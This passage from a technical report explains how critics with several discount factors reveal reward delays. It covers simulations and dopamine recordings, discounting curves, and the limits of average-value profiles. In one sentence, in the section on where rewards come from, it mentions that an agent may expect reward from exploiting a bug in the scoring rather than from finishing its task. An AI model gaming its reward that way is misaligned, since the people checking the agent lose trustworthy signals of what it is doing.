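so the agent can learn W like an ordinary value, with the value at the lower discount factor in the place of the reward. For a certain reward of 1 at step 10, the values at 0.997 and 0.99 are about 0.970 and 0.904, and the difference is only 0.066. If V₂ is correct and W is 5% too large, the delay is off by only half a step. Romoff and colleagues wanted faster and more stable learning, not a way to read delays, and a network may find it harder to get a small difference right to within 5%. How large the errors are in practice is a matter for experiments, such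 as those of Masset and colleagues with simulated agents and the dopamine neurons of mice.

### All heads must value the same policy

The derivation divides V₁ by V₂, which assumes that both values describe the same future. That future depends on the agent's actions, so both values must be for the same policy. This is easy to get wrong because a critic's heads can take the same state as input but estimate values for different policies.

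Fedus and colleagues write all their values for a single policy π, but they compute them "through standard Q-learning". If each head is updated using the next action with the highest value in its own estimates, a head with a low discount factor learns the value of a more short-sighted policy than a head with a high one. Multi-Rainbow, one version of their agent, follows a single policy because it always acts on the values for one fixed discount factor, but this doesn't make the other heads learn that policy's value.

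A task from *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) shows what can go wrong with a single discount factor. The agent starts in the corner of a grid, can only move up or right, and ends the run by entering one of six cells on the diagonal. The nearest cell takes two moves to reach and gives 40 or nothing with equal chance. The next takes four moves and gives 70 or nothing with the same odds. In this report's terms, these are expected rewards of 20 at step 1 and 35 at step 3. The four-move cell has the highest value of the six at γ = 0.8 (17.92), but lowering γ to 0.5 makes the nearest cell best, with a value of 10.

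If each head maximizes separately, the engineer will read 17.92 and 10 from the critic, and the formula will give an expected reward of 23.6 at a delay of 1.2 steps, which none of the six cells offers. If both heads evaluated the policy of going to the cell that takes four moves, the value at γ = 0.5 would be 4.375, and the formula would correctly give 35 at step 3.

Reinke intentionally has each part of the agent learn its own policy, so that the agent can switch policies when the task changes. To read off delays, Reinke must first find which parts have learned the same route, by comparing neighbouring pairs. In a task without randomness where only goals give rewards, if three parts with neighbouring discount factors share a route, both neighbouring pairs must give the same delay. In general, a mismatch could mean either that the parts follow different policies or that one policy leads to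 rewards at several steps, as in F, and the engineer can't tell which from the values alone.

Training all the heads on one policy from the start is safer. In the Q-learning update, every head can use the next action that the agent's policy would choose, instead of the action with the highest value under that head. In methods such as PPO, the critic already estimates the value of the current policy, so extra heads trained the same way will too. Romoff and colleagues define all their values for one policy and combine their method with PPO. A smaller mismatch can remain during learning. Romoff and colleagues expect short-horizon values to be learned faster than long-horizon ones, so after the policy changes, the heads with high discount factors may reflect the old policy for a while.

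## Does the separation work in simulated learners and in dopamine neurons?

The two-factor formula recovers the delay of a single reward exactly if the values are perfect. Masset and colleagues tested whether the delay can still be recovered from values learned from experience, first in simulated agents and then in recordings of dopamine neurons in mice.

### Reading delays on a 15-state track

The simulated agent walks along a track of 15 states and gets one reward on the way. An episode consists of many walks along the same track. The reward's size (1 to 10) and arrival time (step 1 to step 15) vary between episodes. The agent starts each episode with no knowledge and learns the value of the first state with the temporal-difference rule, separately for the discount factors 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. The track has no branches, so the three values can't describe different policies.

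A small neural network, the decoder, then takes the three values and picks one of 15 answers for the arrival step. Its only feedback is whether the answer was right. Over 2,000 training episodes, it must learn which patterns of values go with which delay, regardless of reward size. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

For comparison, the researchers gave the decoder three values that all had the same discount factor, so it had as many inputs as before but no variety of factors. They tried factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 and kept the best result. They ran a similar comparison with two distinct factors. With a single factor, some futures have exactly the same value, but others differ slightly, so a precise enough decoder could memorize which value belongs to which of the 150 combinations. To prevent this, the researchers varied the learning rate and the number of updates from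 episode to episode.

With several discount factors, the decoder could identify the delay independently of the reward's size, which it could not do reliably with one. Masset and colleagues also simulated a variant that mixed the estimates slightly, because neighbouring circuits in a brain probably share some activity. When the agent updated one estimate in this variant, 10% of the next state's value came from the average over all the discount factors. With three factors, the decoder identified the exact step in 82% of test episodes. When they replaced the next state's value entirely with the average, decoding the time became impossible.

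They also put two rewards on the track and asked for both arrival times. Five factors gave more accurate answers than three, which fits the counting argument from the previous section, since two rewards have four unknowns and three values can't always determine them.

However, training on thousands of examples with known answers made decoding much easier, as did the assumption, in effect built into the decoder, that every future contained a single reward within 15 steps. Masset and colleagues chose a trained decoder partly because inverting the values directly is very sensitive to noise. Their result shows that the delay can be recovered from three learned values, but an engineer examining an unfamiliar critic would have less information with which to recover it.

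### Before learning has finished

A value may be low because the reward is far away, or only because the agent hasn't walked the track often enough. In another of the four tasks, the researchers fixed the reward at 1 and varied its arrival time and the number of walks. They again used the decoder to identify the arrival time, and in the variant with slight mixing it was right in 92% of episodes.

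It works because unfinished learning shrinks all the values by the same proportion. Take a state d steps before a reward of size m, and suppose that all estimates start at 0. At any point in training, its value is

V = γᵈ · m · f

where f is the fraction of the final value that the agent has learned so far. The update for this state moves its fraction a step of size α towards the fraction of the next state:

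f(s) ← f(s) + α[f(s′) − f(s)]

f does not depend on the discount factor, so it is the same for every head. Dividing one head's value by another's cancels f, along with the size and the probability.

In the corridor from the first section, the delay from X to the reward of 1 is 2 steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, the values of X develop like this:

| Walks so far | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 | Delay from the formula | p · m from the formula |
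|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.262 | 0.081 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.720 | 0.222 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Learning finished | 0.810 | 0.250 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The estimated delay is correct as soon as the first trace of the reward reaches X. But with too little experience, the learner underestimates the reward's size or probability, so the engineer still can't tell a poorly learned reward from a minor one.

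Masset and colleagues tested agents on a harder version of the task, in which the path forked. Each branch was 5 to 15 steps long, and the agent had walked it between 1 and 99 times. An agent with one discount factor can mistake the more familiar branch for the shorter one. Agents with several discount factors could compare the branches' lengths even when they had walked one more often than the other.

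The cancellation requires all heads to have the same learning rate and to start from similar values. If every estimate in the corridor had started at 0.5 instead of 0, the formula would give a delay of 1.4 steps after 20 walks. The proof by Masset and colleagues also assumes that rewards are positive and always come at the same steps, although their sizes may vary. With several rewards, the arrival steps remain correct but their relative sizes don't, because a late reward takes longer to affect the estimates at earlier steps. After 20 walks, a reward at step 2 has reached 32% of its final weight, and a reward at step 5 only about 1%. A mean arrival time calculated at that stage would be too early.

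### Choosing which horizon to trust

In the two remaining tasks, the decoder had to report a value instead of a time. In one, this was the reward's hyperbolic value, R/(1 + 0.9t) for a reward of size R at step t. This curve falls quickly at first and then slowly, and no single exponential matches it. But the size and delay are enough to compute a reward's value under any discount curve, and the decoder with three factors and slight mixing got 94% right.

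In the other task, every state also gave a small random reward, and the agent walked the track only once. The decoder had to estimate what the first state's value at γ = 0.9 would be without this noise. A low discount factor helps when the real reward is near, because it excludes most of the noise after it, but only a high factor gives enough weight to a distant reward. The decoder therefore needs a rough estimate of the reward's distance to select the most reliable value. It was correct in 93% of episodes.

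The same idea was tested with choices in a maze with two forks. At one fork the large reward came late, after many small random ones, and at the other it came early. Agents chose correctly 77% of the time with a discount factor of 0.6, 83% with 0.99, and 94% with both.

Of these experiments, only the one with the game Lunar Lander used a deep network to learn the values. The network chose its actions with a discount factor of 0.99 and had heads for 25 other factors between 0.6 and 0.99. After training, Masset and colleagues compared each head's ranking of game states with the agent's actual returns, discounted at 0.99. Heads with lower factors ranked the states more accurately near the landing site, while heads with higher factors were more accurate far from it.

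So even a head trained for exactly the right discount factor may not give the best estimate. But the experiment measured only whether the heads ranked states correctly. Calculating a delay requires the right ratio between two heads' values, and a head can rank every state correctly while all its values are 20% too high.

### Delays in the responses of dopamine neurons

The second half of the study looks for the same code in dopamine neurons, whose firing resembles the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). When a mouse smells an odour that predicts a reward, no reward has come yet, so r is zero. The mouse can't know which odour is coming, so V(s) is the same for every odour. Any difference in a neuron's response between odours should come from γV(s′), the discounted value of what the odour predicts.

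In an experiment with eight mice, each of four odours was followed by a drop of water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). The mice began to lick later when the odour meant a longer wait, so they had learned the delays. The researchers identified 78 dopamine neurons and analysed 50 of them, leaving out those that fired too little, lay too far to the side, or had responses that a discount curve could not predict. The average response was weaker for longer delays, but individual neurons differed a lot. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while in others the response weakened gradually as the delay increased.

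For each neuron, Masset and colleagues fitted the response to a delay of τ seconds with

response = b + a · γ^τ

where b is the neuron's baseline, a is its gain and γ is its discount factor per second. The discount factors averaged 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron at 0.56 values a reward 9.375 seconds away at less than half a percent of an immediate one, while a neuron at 0.9 would still value it at 37%. The fit has three free parameters for only four delays, but the discount factors were stable. When the researchers split the trials in half and fitted each half separately, the two sets of discount factors had an average correlation of 0.93.

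They then decoded the delay without training a decoder. They made a table of how much each of the 50 neurons should discount a reward at each of 120 delays, spaced a tenth of a second apart up to 12 seconds. This is the matrix G from the previous section, with neurons in place of heads. It has no exact inverse, so they used an approximate one that suppresses the patterns most sensitive to noise. They took the discount factors from one half of the trials and the responses from the other half. This produced a curve of when a reward was likely to come.

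The curves closely matched the true delays. At all four delays, they were more accurate than curves from shuffled data, in which each response was assigned to the wrong neuron. Curves from simulated neurons with the same number of trials were about as accurate, so the remaining inaccuracy probably comes mostly from the small amount of data.

The comparison with a single discount factor was less clear. In the single-factor model, all neurons share the average factor, and each neuron's response gives a separate estimate of the delay. The method with many factors did better at 1.5, 3.75 and 9.375 seconds, though the advantage was less certain at 3.75 (p = 0.0135) than at the other two. At 0.6 seconds, the single-factor model was closer to the true delay (one-tailed p = 1).

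One possible reason is that the researchers scaled each neuron's strongest response to 1 before decoding. Most neurons respond most strongly to the odour that signals the shortest delay, so nearly all of them would have a scaled response of about 1 to that odour. This flat pattern across neurons resembles the pattern for an immediate reward.

The very small p-values at other delays, some below 10⁻³⁰, also need careful interpretation because they come from 200 random splits of the same recordings. They show that the result doesn't depend on which trials went into which half, but they are much weaker evidence that it would hold in new mice. Most of the decoding also pooled neurons from different animals. Only two mice had enough neurons for separate decoding, which worked in both but was a little less accurate.

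### The reward's size never changed

In the odour task, every reward was the same certain drop of water. Only the delay could therefore make a neuron's response differ between odours, so the experiment could not show whether the neurons separate delay from size. The analysis also removed information about size, because it rescaled the responses before decoding and made each final curve add up to 1. Even the single-factor model assumed a known reward size, and when the size is known, one value is enough in principle to give the delay.

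The recordings do show that dopamine neurons have the variety of discount factors that the separation requires. If each neuron's response is proportional to the reward's size, a larger reward would raise all the responses by the same factor and leave their ratios unchanged. The simulations tested this step by using rewards that ranged from 1 to 10. To test it in neurons, an experimenter would have to vary size and delay independently, for example with one odour for a small reward soon and another for a large reward later.

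The decoding was also not fully independent, because the discount factors came from responses to the same four odours whose delays the method then had to recover, although the trials were different. In a second task, which gives a stricter test, thirteen mice watched a virtual corridor move past at constant speed and got water 7.35 seconds after it started moving. As the reward approached, some neurons increased their firing, some decreased it, and some decreased it before increasing it.

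Different discount factors can explain all three patterns. A neuron's error is positive when the value rises faster than its discounting predicts, and negative when the value rises more slowly. Masset and colleagues fitted one value curve for all 90 neurons and a separate discount factor for each, with an average of 0.42. A model with a separate value curve for each neuron gave almost the same ranking of neurons.

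The researchers recorded 43 neurons in both tasks on the same day. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.45 (p = 0.0013). This suggests that a neuron keeps some of its discounting from task to task, although the ranking in one task accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Decoding the odour responses with the discount factors from the corridor again worked better than with shuffled data at the three longer delays, but not at 0.6 seconds.

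### Exponential or hyperbolic?

The decoding assumes that each neuron discounts exponentially, by the same proportion for every second of delay. Kobayashi and Schultz had argued in 2008 that single dopamine neurons discount hyperbolically. According to the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, monkeys' choices showed that delays of 4, 8 and 16 seconds lowered a reward's value by about 25%, 50% and 75% compared with a delay of 2 seconds. A second review, *Updating dopamine reward signals*, adds that a hyperbolic curve fitted these choices significantly better than an exponential one. Dopamine responses to the reward itself grew with the delay, and hyperbolic curves generally fitted these responses better too.

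The two curves are hard to tell apart with so few delays. If both pass through 50% at 8 seconds, the exponential curve predicts remaining values of 79% at 4 seconds and 20% at 16 seconds, and the hyperbolic curve predicts 75% and 30%. The rounded figures from the monkeys are 75% and 25%. The curves differ clearly only at the longest delay, 16 seconds, where the data fall halfway between them.

In the mice, the exponential curve fitted the 50 neurons better (p = 2.2 × 10⁻⁵). Masset and colleagues think the earlier study reached the opposite result because it used responses to unannounced rewards as the measure for zero delay. Surprising rewards cause especially strong responses, partly because any striking event causes a strong response. That would exaggerate the first drop in the curve, and a steep early drop is typical of hyperbolic discounting. Their choice of neurons may have favoured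 the exponential curve a little, because they left out neurons whose responses that curve failed to predict.

A whole animal's choices can still be hyperbolic, as in the model by Kurth-Nelson and Redish. So neither an animal's choices nor a signal averaged over many neurons can show how a single neuron discounts.

Size and delay could be separated even if discounting were hyperbolic. If two neurons discounted hyperbolically at different rates, dividing one response by the other would still cancel the reward's size and leave a ratio that depends on the delay. But a decoder would need different curves, and the neurons would not be following the simple temporal-difference rule, which produces exponential discounting.

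### Other evidence on how the brain discounts

Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found different discount rates using another method and species. They measured dopamine release in three parts of the striatum, a deep brain region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Five rats heard tones that signaled a 75% chance of a sugar pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. The response to the 0.6-second tone was only slightly weaker than the response to an immediate, unannounced pellet in the ventral (lower) striatum, but much weaker in the dorsolateral (upper outer) part. Discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral part, slower in the dorsomedial (upper inner) part and slowest in the ventral part, whether the researchers fitted exponential or hyperbolic curves.

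Masset and colleagues' objection to the older study could also be made to the comparison with unannounced pellets. But a separate task, in which the chance of a reward kept changing, gave the same order. Dopamine responses in the dorsolateral part reflected only the most recent rewards, while those in the ventral part reflected a much longer history. Similarly, *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* reports that in monkeys, dopamine neurons in the lower, inner part of the midbrain reflect more distant rewards than those in the upper, outer part.

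Mohebi and colleagues measured the dopamine released in a whole patch of tissue, not the activity of single neurons, and they did not try to decode delays. But their work shows why real heads may not be equally undertrained. In another experiment, different rats learned tones that signalled a 75%, 25% or 0% chance of a pellet, and the ventral striatum was slow to distinguish the tones. The researchers reproduced this with a recurrent neural network whose three parts discounted rewards with time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. (A reward's weight falls to 37% after one time constant.) The part with the longest time constant took the longest to distinguish the tones.

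In the experiment with different chances, a trial brought half a pellet on average and lasted about 26 seconds. By a rough calculation, a learner with a time constant of 1,000 seconds therefore expects a discounted total of around 20 pellets at any moment, and the best tone adds at most 0.75 pellets to that. When rewards keep coming, a head with a high discount factor has to learn a small change in a large number, while a head with a lower factor has already learned it. The ratio of the two heads' values would then give a wrong delay for the announced reward, even though the proof for the single track is correct.

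In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), from the Harvard laboratory behind the mouse study, later measured discounting without delayed rewards. They used light to activate neurons in the striatum whose activity resembles a value, and recorded how dopamine neurons responded. If the value is constant and no reward arrives, the temporal-difference error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1. The dopamine neurons did fire less during steady stimulation, and stronger stimulation produced a larger drop. From the whole pattern of responses, the researchers estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second, close to the average of 0.56 from the odour task. They point out that Sousa and colleagues had found about 0.9, so the typical value is still uncertain.

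These numbers may also arise without discounting if learned values fade, as memories do. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, simulated learners whose values fade a little at every step. Suppose a cue starts a sequence of five states that ends in a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.15, and there is no discounting. The cue's value would settle at 1 if values didn't fade, but if all values fade by 1% per step, it settles at about 0.24. Someone who didn't know about the fading would infer a discount factor of about 0.7 per step. Kato and Morita therefore advise caution in estimating discount factors from dopamine, and cite Masset and colleagues and Mohebi and colleagues.

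Neurons with the same discount factor could seem to have different ones if their circuits forget at different speeds. Forgetting doesn't easily explain the regional pattern in rats, though. Kato and Morita propose less fading in the dorsolateral striatum than in the dorsomedial striatum, which on its own would make discounting look slower in the dorsolateral part, but Mohebi and colleagues found it to be faster there. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) links the gradual rise of dopamine before a reward to the timing of the environment, so a discount factor inferred from that rise in the corridor task may partly reflect the task. Artificial critics don't require this inference, because the engineer sets each head's discount factor.

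## Which expectations look the same at every discount factor?

The main reward always came on the simulated track and in the odour task that Masset and colleagues used, so their experiments couldn't show what can be learned from several discount factors about a reward that may never arrive. Comparing values at several discount factors can show that a payoff is distant, but never that it is uncertain. For example, a second factor separates future A (a certain 1 at step 2) from future C (a one-half chance of 4.646 at step 10) only because their delays differ.

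### Only the averages count

The value is a power series in γ whose coefficients are the expected rewards at each step, and it contains no other information about the future. Two futures with the same expected reward at every step therefore have the same value at every γ, no matter how many heads the critic has or how accurate they are. Any ratio, difference or slope calculated from those values will also be the same.

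Even if the engineer knew the value at every discount factor, they could recover only the expected reward at each delay. Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020) reach the same result in *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by treating the values as a transform of the average rewards, one that can be inverted given the values at all discount factors.

Economists' standard model of choice over time, which adds up discounted utilities and averages the total, has a version of this limit. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lists it among the model's limitations, using the example of a worker who spends each day's wage the same day. The employer could draw the wage once and keep it for life, or draw a new wage from the same distribution every morning. The worker's expected lifetime utility is the same either way, even though a single draw may leave the worker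 poor forever, while with daily draws the good and bad days mostly even out.

The futures in each row of this table have the same profile, so no set of discount factors can separate them:

| One future | Another future | Value at γ = 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 at step 2 | D: 2 at step 2 with a chance of one half | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| B: 2.323 at step 10 | C: 4.646 at step 10 with a chance of one half | 0.0023 | 0.81 | 2.10 |
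| F: 1.586 at step 1 or step 20, with equal chance | 0.793 at step 1 and another 0.793 at step 20, both certain | 0.396 | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| F again | 1.586 at step 1 and another 1.586 at step 20 with a chance of one half, otherwise neither | 0.396 | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| A gain or loss of 2, with equal chance, at step 0 | No reward at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for a diamond at step 2 | 1 for a sapling at step 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

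### Size and probability

Suppose again that an agent turns left, towards C, and gives up a certain and immediate 0.80 on the right. With a second discount factor, the engineer can calculate that the reward on the left is ten steps away and has an expected size of 2.32. This shows that the agent is patient, but not whether it is gambling, because the figures would be the same if it were heading for B, which always gives its reward, or for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 2,323.

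Only outside knowledge of the reward's size would make it possible to tell size and probability apart. Adding more heads would not help, because size and probability affect the values at all discount factors in the same way.

### One payment, two payments or none

From four values of F, Prony's method correctly found an expected reward of 0.793 at step 1 and the same at step 20. But F never gives a reward of 0.793. It gives a single reward of 1.586, at step 1 in half the runs and at step 20 in the rest. A future that always gives 0.793 at both steps would have produced the same profile. An engineer who read the profile as a schedule of rewards would therefore expect one at step 1 in every run, but half the runs give no reward until step 20.

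The profile also leaves out how rewards at different steps are linked. In F, exactly one of the early and late rewards occurs, so every run yields 1.586 in total. In the other future in the table, either both rewards occur or neither does, so half the runs yield 3.17 and the rest yield nothing. In both futures, each reward has an even chance of occurring and is worth 1.586.

This makes the pair harder to separate than A and D. Changing the reward scale, for example by training another head on the square root of each reward, would distinguish a sure 1 from an even chance of 2, but it would not help with the linked payments. Tano and colleagues point out that knowing the full distribution of rewards at every future step is not enough to know the distribution of their sum.

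One reward often depends on whether the agent has earned another. In Crafter, making an iron pickaxe and collecting a diamond each earn a reward of 1, and the agent can't collect the diamond without the pickaxe. A profile could show an average reward of 0.5 at each of the two steps, but it wouldn't show that the second reward comes only in runs that contain the first.

People also care about how payoffs are linked. *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* describes an experiment in which participants, on average, disliked payoffs that tend to be good together and bad together. Anyone with that preference would choose F over the both-or-neither future, but the critic gives both futures the same value.

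### Gains and losses that cancel

Tano and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that gains or loses 2 at each of the first two steps and 1 at each of the next two, with gains and losses equally likely. The average reward is 0 at every step, so the value is 0 at every discount factor. A critic with a hundred heads would have the same outputs for this agent as for one that will never receive anything, even if the stakes were 200 instead of 2.

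Gains and losses cancel at every discount factor only if they fall on the same step. If the agent expects a gain of 1 at step 2 and a loss of 1 at step 10, the value is γ² − γ¹⁰, which is 0.46 at γ = 0.9 and above 0 at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Comparing values at several discount factors can therefore reveal a loss that follows a gain, as long as the average reward at the later step is negative. It can't reveal a rare large loss that a slightly larger usual gain offsets at the same step. For example, a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 99% chance of gaining 1.01 average to almost 0.

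Some amounts cancel before the critic receives them. When a Crafter agent earns 1 for an achievement and loses 0.1 for a point of health in the same step, its reward is 0.9, which doesn't show that the agent was hurt.

### Where the reward comes from

Each of Crafter's 22 achievements is worth 1, so a diamond and a sapling collected at the same step add the same amount to the value at every discount factor. Equal rewards behind two equally distant doors also add the same amount. So does a reward of 1 that an agent expects at a given step, whether it expects the reward for finishing its task or for exploiting a bug in the scoring. For someone checking an agent's behaviour, the difference between finishing the task and exploiting a bug may matter far more than the delay.

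The delay can still help identify the source if the engineer knows the environment. If the nearest sapling is five steps away and the only diamond is fifty steps away, a single expected reward at step 50 probably doesn't come from the sapling. But this inference requires a map of the environment, which the engineer can't get from the critic's values.

Animals face this problem in practice because food and water are not interchangeable. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) models an animal that learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by its current needs. If an animal had learned only a single total, it could not tell how much of that total came from water once it became thirsty.

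### A risk of losing the reward during the wait

So far, the probability of a reward has not depended on its delay. Often it does, because food may spoil or a competitor may take it. Suppose a reward of size m is d steps away and the agent has a chance h of losing it at each step. The reward survives all d steps with probability (1 − h)ᵈ, so its value is

V = m(γ(1 − h))ᵈ

Dividing the values at two discount factors gives V₁/V₂ = (γ₁/γ₂)ᵈ, just as for a certain reward, because the risk cancels. The two-factor formula therefore recovers the delay correctly. What remains is m(1 − h)ᵈ, in which size and risk are still mixed. An expected reward of 2.323 at step 10 could be any of these:

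| Risk of loss per step | Chance that the reward survives | Reward size |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.32 |
| 1% | 90% | 2.57 |
| 6.7% | 50% | 4.65 |
| 20% | 11% | 21.6 |

If the agent can see at each step that the reward is still there, its value grows by a factor of 1/(γ(1 − h)) per step during the wait, where h is the risk of losing the reward at each step. At γ = 0.9 and a risk of 6.7%, the value grows 19% per step, compared with 11% for a certain reward. An engineer who watches several steps can calculate h from this difference, but can't do so from the values at the starting state. However, a run of good news about the reward's size would cause the same growth.

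For a steady stream of payments that may stop for good, however, the values at two discount factors are enough to find both the payment size and the risk of stopping. If each payment is r and the stream has a chance h of ending after each one, its value is r/(1 − γ(1 − h)). With payments of 0.1 and a 5% risk, for example, the value is 0.690 at γ = 0.9 and 0.190 at γ = 0.5, and no other combination of r and h gives both. But the engineer has to know that the stream has this form, because payments that start at 0.1 and are certain to continue but shrink by 5% each time have the same value at every discount factor.

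The discount factor can represent a risk. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare discounting across several fields and argue that its most important source is the risk of being unable to collect a reward later. They note that in reinforcement learning γ is mostly chosen for computational convenience, but can also be interpreted as a risk per step. A guaranteed reward at γ = 0.9 has the same value as an equal reward at γ = 0.99 with a 9.1% risk of loss per step, whatever the delay. An engineer can tell these cases apart by looking up γ, but a biologist who infers an animal's discount factor from its choices can't. However, Tannira and Bettencourt report that the risk of death alone would produce discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in humans and animals.

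### Why uncertain timing raises the value

F delivers its 1.586 after 10.5 steps on average. At γ = 0.9, F is worth 0.81, while a guaranteed 1.586 at step 10 is worth only 0.55, even though it arrives slightly sooner than F's average. F is worth more because moving the reward from step 10 to step 1 raises its weight from 0.35 to 0.90, which is more than twice the loss from moving it to step 20, where its weight is 0.12.

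This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The discount curve is convex, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. For a random arrival step T,

E[γᵀ] ≥ γ^E[T]

At γ = 0.99, the curve is almost straight over 20 steps, so the advantage nearly disappears. F's average weight is 0.904, compared with 0.900 for a reward exactly 10.5 steps away.

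An agent that chooses F over the certain reward at step 10 does so because half of F's expected reward comes early. It would give the same value to two certain rewards of 0.793, one at step 1 and one at step 20, so its choice doesn't show that it likes to gamble on timing.

Economists call a fixed prize with a random date a time lottery. In *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) show that anyone who maximizes average discounted utility must prefer the random date to a certain date equal to its mean. Their working paper, *Time Lotteries* (2018), notes that this holds for every convex discount curve, including the hyperbolic one, and discount curves are usually convex.

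Most people don't share this preference for uncertain dates. The researchers gave 197 participants five choices between two payment options with the same average delay, one with a more uncertain date than the other. One choice was between $15 in two weeks and a lottery that paid $15 in one week with 75% probability and in five weeks otherwise. At a discount factor of 0.9 per week, the certain date is worth $12.15 and the lottery $12.34. But on the first question, the less risky date was chosen by 56% of the group with delays of up to five weeks and 66% of the group with delays of up to twelve. Only 10% of the first group and 3% of the second chose the more uncertain date all five times. By contrast, earlier work cited in the paper found that foraging animals tend to prefer uncertain delays.

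One way to model the human preference is to apply a function φ to each outcome's discounted value before averaging, which gives E[φ(γᵀm)]. If φ is the logarithm, this becomes ln m + E[T] ln γ, so the delay affects the result only through its mean. A function more concave than the logarithm gives a higher value to a certain date than to an uncertain one with the same mean delay. In general, this method requires the distribution of the discounted total across runs, which a set of averages doesn't contain.

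The alternative also has a drawback, which appears in a choice between two coin tosses. One pays either $20 now or $10 later, and the other pays either $10 now or $20 later. It seems natural to prefer the first, which pairs the larger prize with the earlier date, and a critic's values always rank it higher. With the logarithm the two tie, and with a function that bends more, the second ranks higher. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that in a very broad class of models, choosing a certain date over a random one with the same mean even once implies a reversal of this kind in some choice. So the critic's preference for uncertain timing is not simply a mistake, though the people who rely on the agent may not want it.

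### Size and probability in dopamine neurons

The responses of dopamine neurons seem to combine size and probability in much the same way. In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) trained monkeys with pictures that each signalled a volume of juice and the chance of getting it. The neurons responded more strongly when the expected volume (volume multiplied by probability) was larger. They responded more to a picture that signalled 0.15 ml for certain than to one that signalled an even chance of 0.15 ml, but less than to one that signalled an even chance of 0.5 ml.

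Tobler and colleagues then measured separately how sensitive each of 57 neurons was to size and to probability. Neurons that were more sensitive to one tended to be more sensitive to the other (R² = 0.23), and the researchers concluded that the neurons encode a combination of size and probability "rather than distinguishing between the two". In his later review, *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, Schultz writes that the responses don't distinguish probability from size when the expected value is the same.

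That is a stronger statement than the experiment supports, because no two pictures had the same expected volume. A direct test would compare, say, a certain 0.15 ml with an even chance of 0.3 ml. The correlation is also weak evidence, since it would appear if some neurons responded more strongly to every picture. Still, the average response rose steadily with expected volume, as it should if the neurons signal expected value.

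The review also reports that a longer delay weakened the dopamine response in the same way as a smaller reward did. The differences in discounting that Masset and colleagues found between neurons could help distinguish the two, because a longer delay weakens some neurons' responses more than others'. If each response is proportional to expected value, a lower probability would weaken them all by the same proportion, as a smaller reward would, so information about uncertainty would have to come from another signal. In about a third of dopamine neurons, activity also builds up slowly before the reward is due, and the review describes this as a candidate because the build-up is strongest when the chance of reward is one half.

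## What separates a sure payoff from an uncertain one?

Future A gives a certain reward of 1 at step 2, while future D gives an even chance of 2 or nothing at the same step. At γ = 0.9, A's return is 0.81 in every run, and D's is 1.62 in half the runs and 0 in the rest. Their average returns are equal at every discount factor, so a critic that predicts only the average can't show which future is uncertain. A distributional critic can, because it predicts how likely each possible return is, with one possible return for A and two for D.

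Researchers developed these critics mainly to improve performance, and Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Opponent Striatal Circuit for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, mention large gains on a wide range of tasks. One reason, Tano and colleagues suggest, is that the network has to represent two states differently when their returns have the same average but a different spread.

### Learning the spread from experience

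In one version of the method, the critic keeps several estimates for each state. Some move further after good surprises, and others move further after bad ones. Estimate i has two learning rates, αᵢ⁺ and αᵢ⁻:

δᵢ = r + γṼ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + αᵢ⁺δᵢ if δᵢ is positive

Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + αᵢ⁻δᵢ if δᵢ is negative

Here Ṽ(s′) is a random draw from the returns that the critic predicts for the next state.

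Just before D's reward, the agent is about to get 2 or nothing. An estimate with equal learning rates settles at the average, 1. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, the estimate settles at 1.5, where the upward and downward corrections balance: 3 × (2 − 1.5) = 1.5 − 0. If α⁻ is three times α⁺, it settles at 0.5. A's reward doesn't vary, so all three estimates settle at 1 just before it. Two steps earlier, the estimates for A are all 0.81, while those for D are 0.81 with equal rates, 1.215 with the larger α⁺ and 0.405 with the larger α⁻.

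This rule is more complicated than ordinary temporal-difference learning because the critic has to compute a whole distribution that fits all its estimates for the next state before it can make the random draw. Tano and colleagues note that a simpler rule, in which each estimate is updated using only its counterpart in the next state, doesn't always converge to the correct distribution.

### Sure or uncertain, early or late

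With only one discount factor, a distributional critic can't distinguish early rewards from late ones. Future B (a certain 2.323 at step 10) also gives a return of 0.81 in every run, just like A. Future C (an even chance of 4.646 at step 10) gives 0 or 1.62, just like D. Averages at two discount factors have the opposite weakness:

| | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | A: return at γ = 0.9 is always 0.81; average at γ = 0.5 is 0.25 | B: return at γ = 0.9 is always 0.81; average at γ = 0.5 is 0.0023 |
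| **Chance of one half** | D: return at γ = 0.9 is 0 or 1.62; average at γ = 0.5 is 0.25 | C: return at γ = 0.9 is 0 or 1.62; average at γ = 0.5 is 0.0023 |

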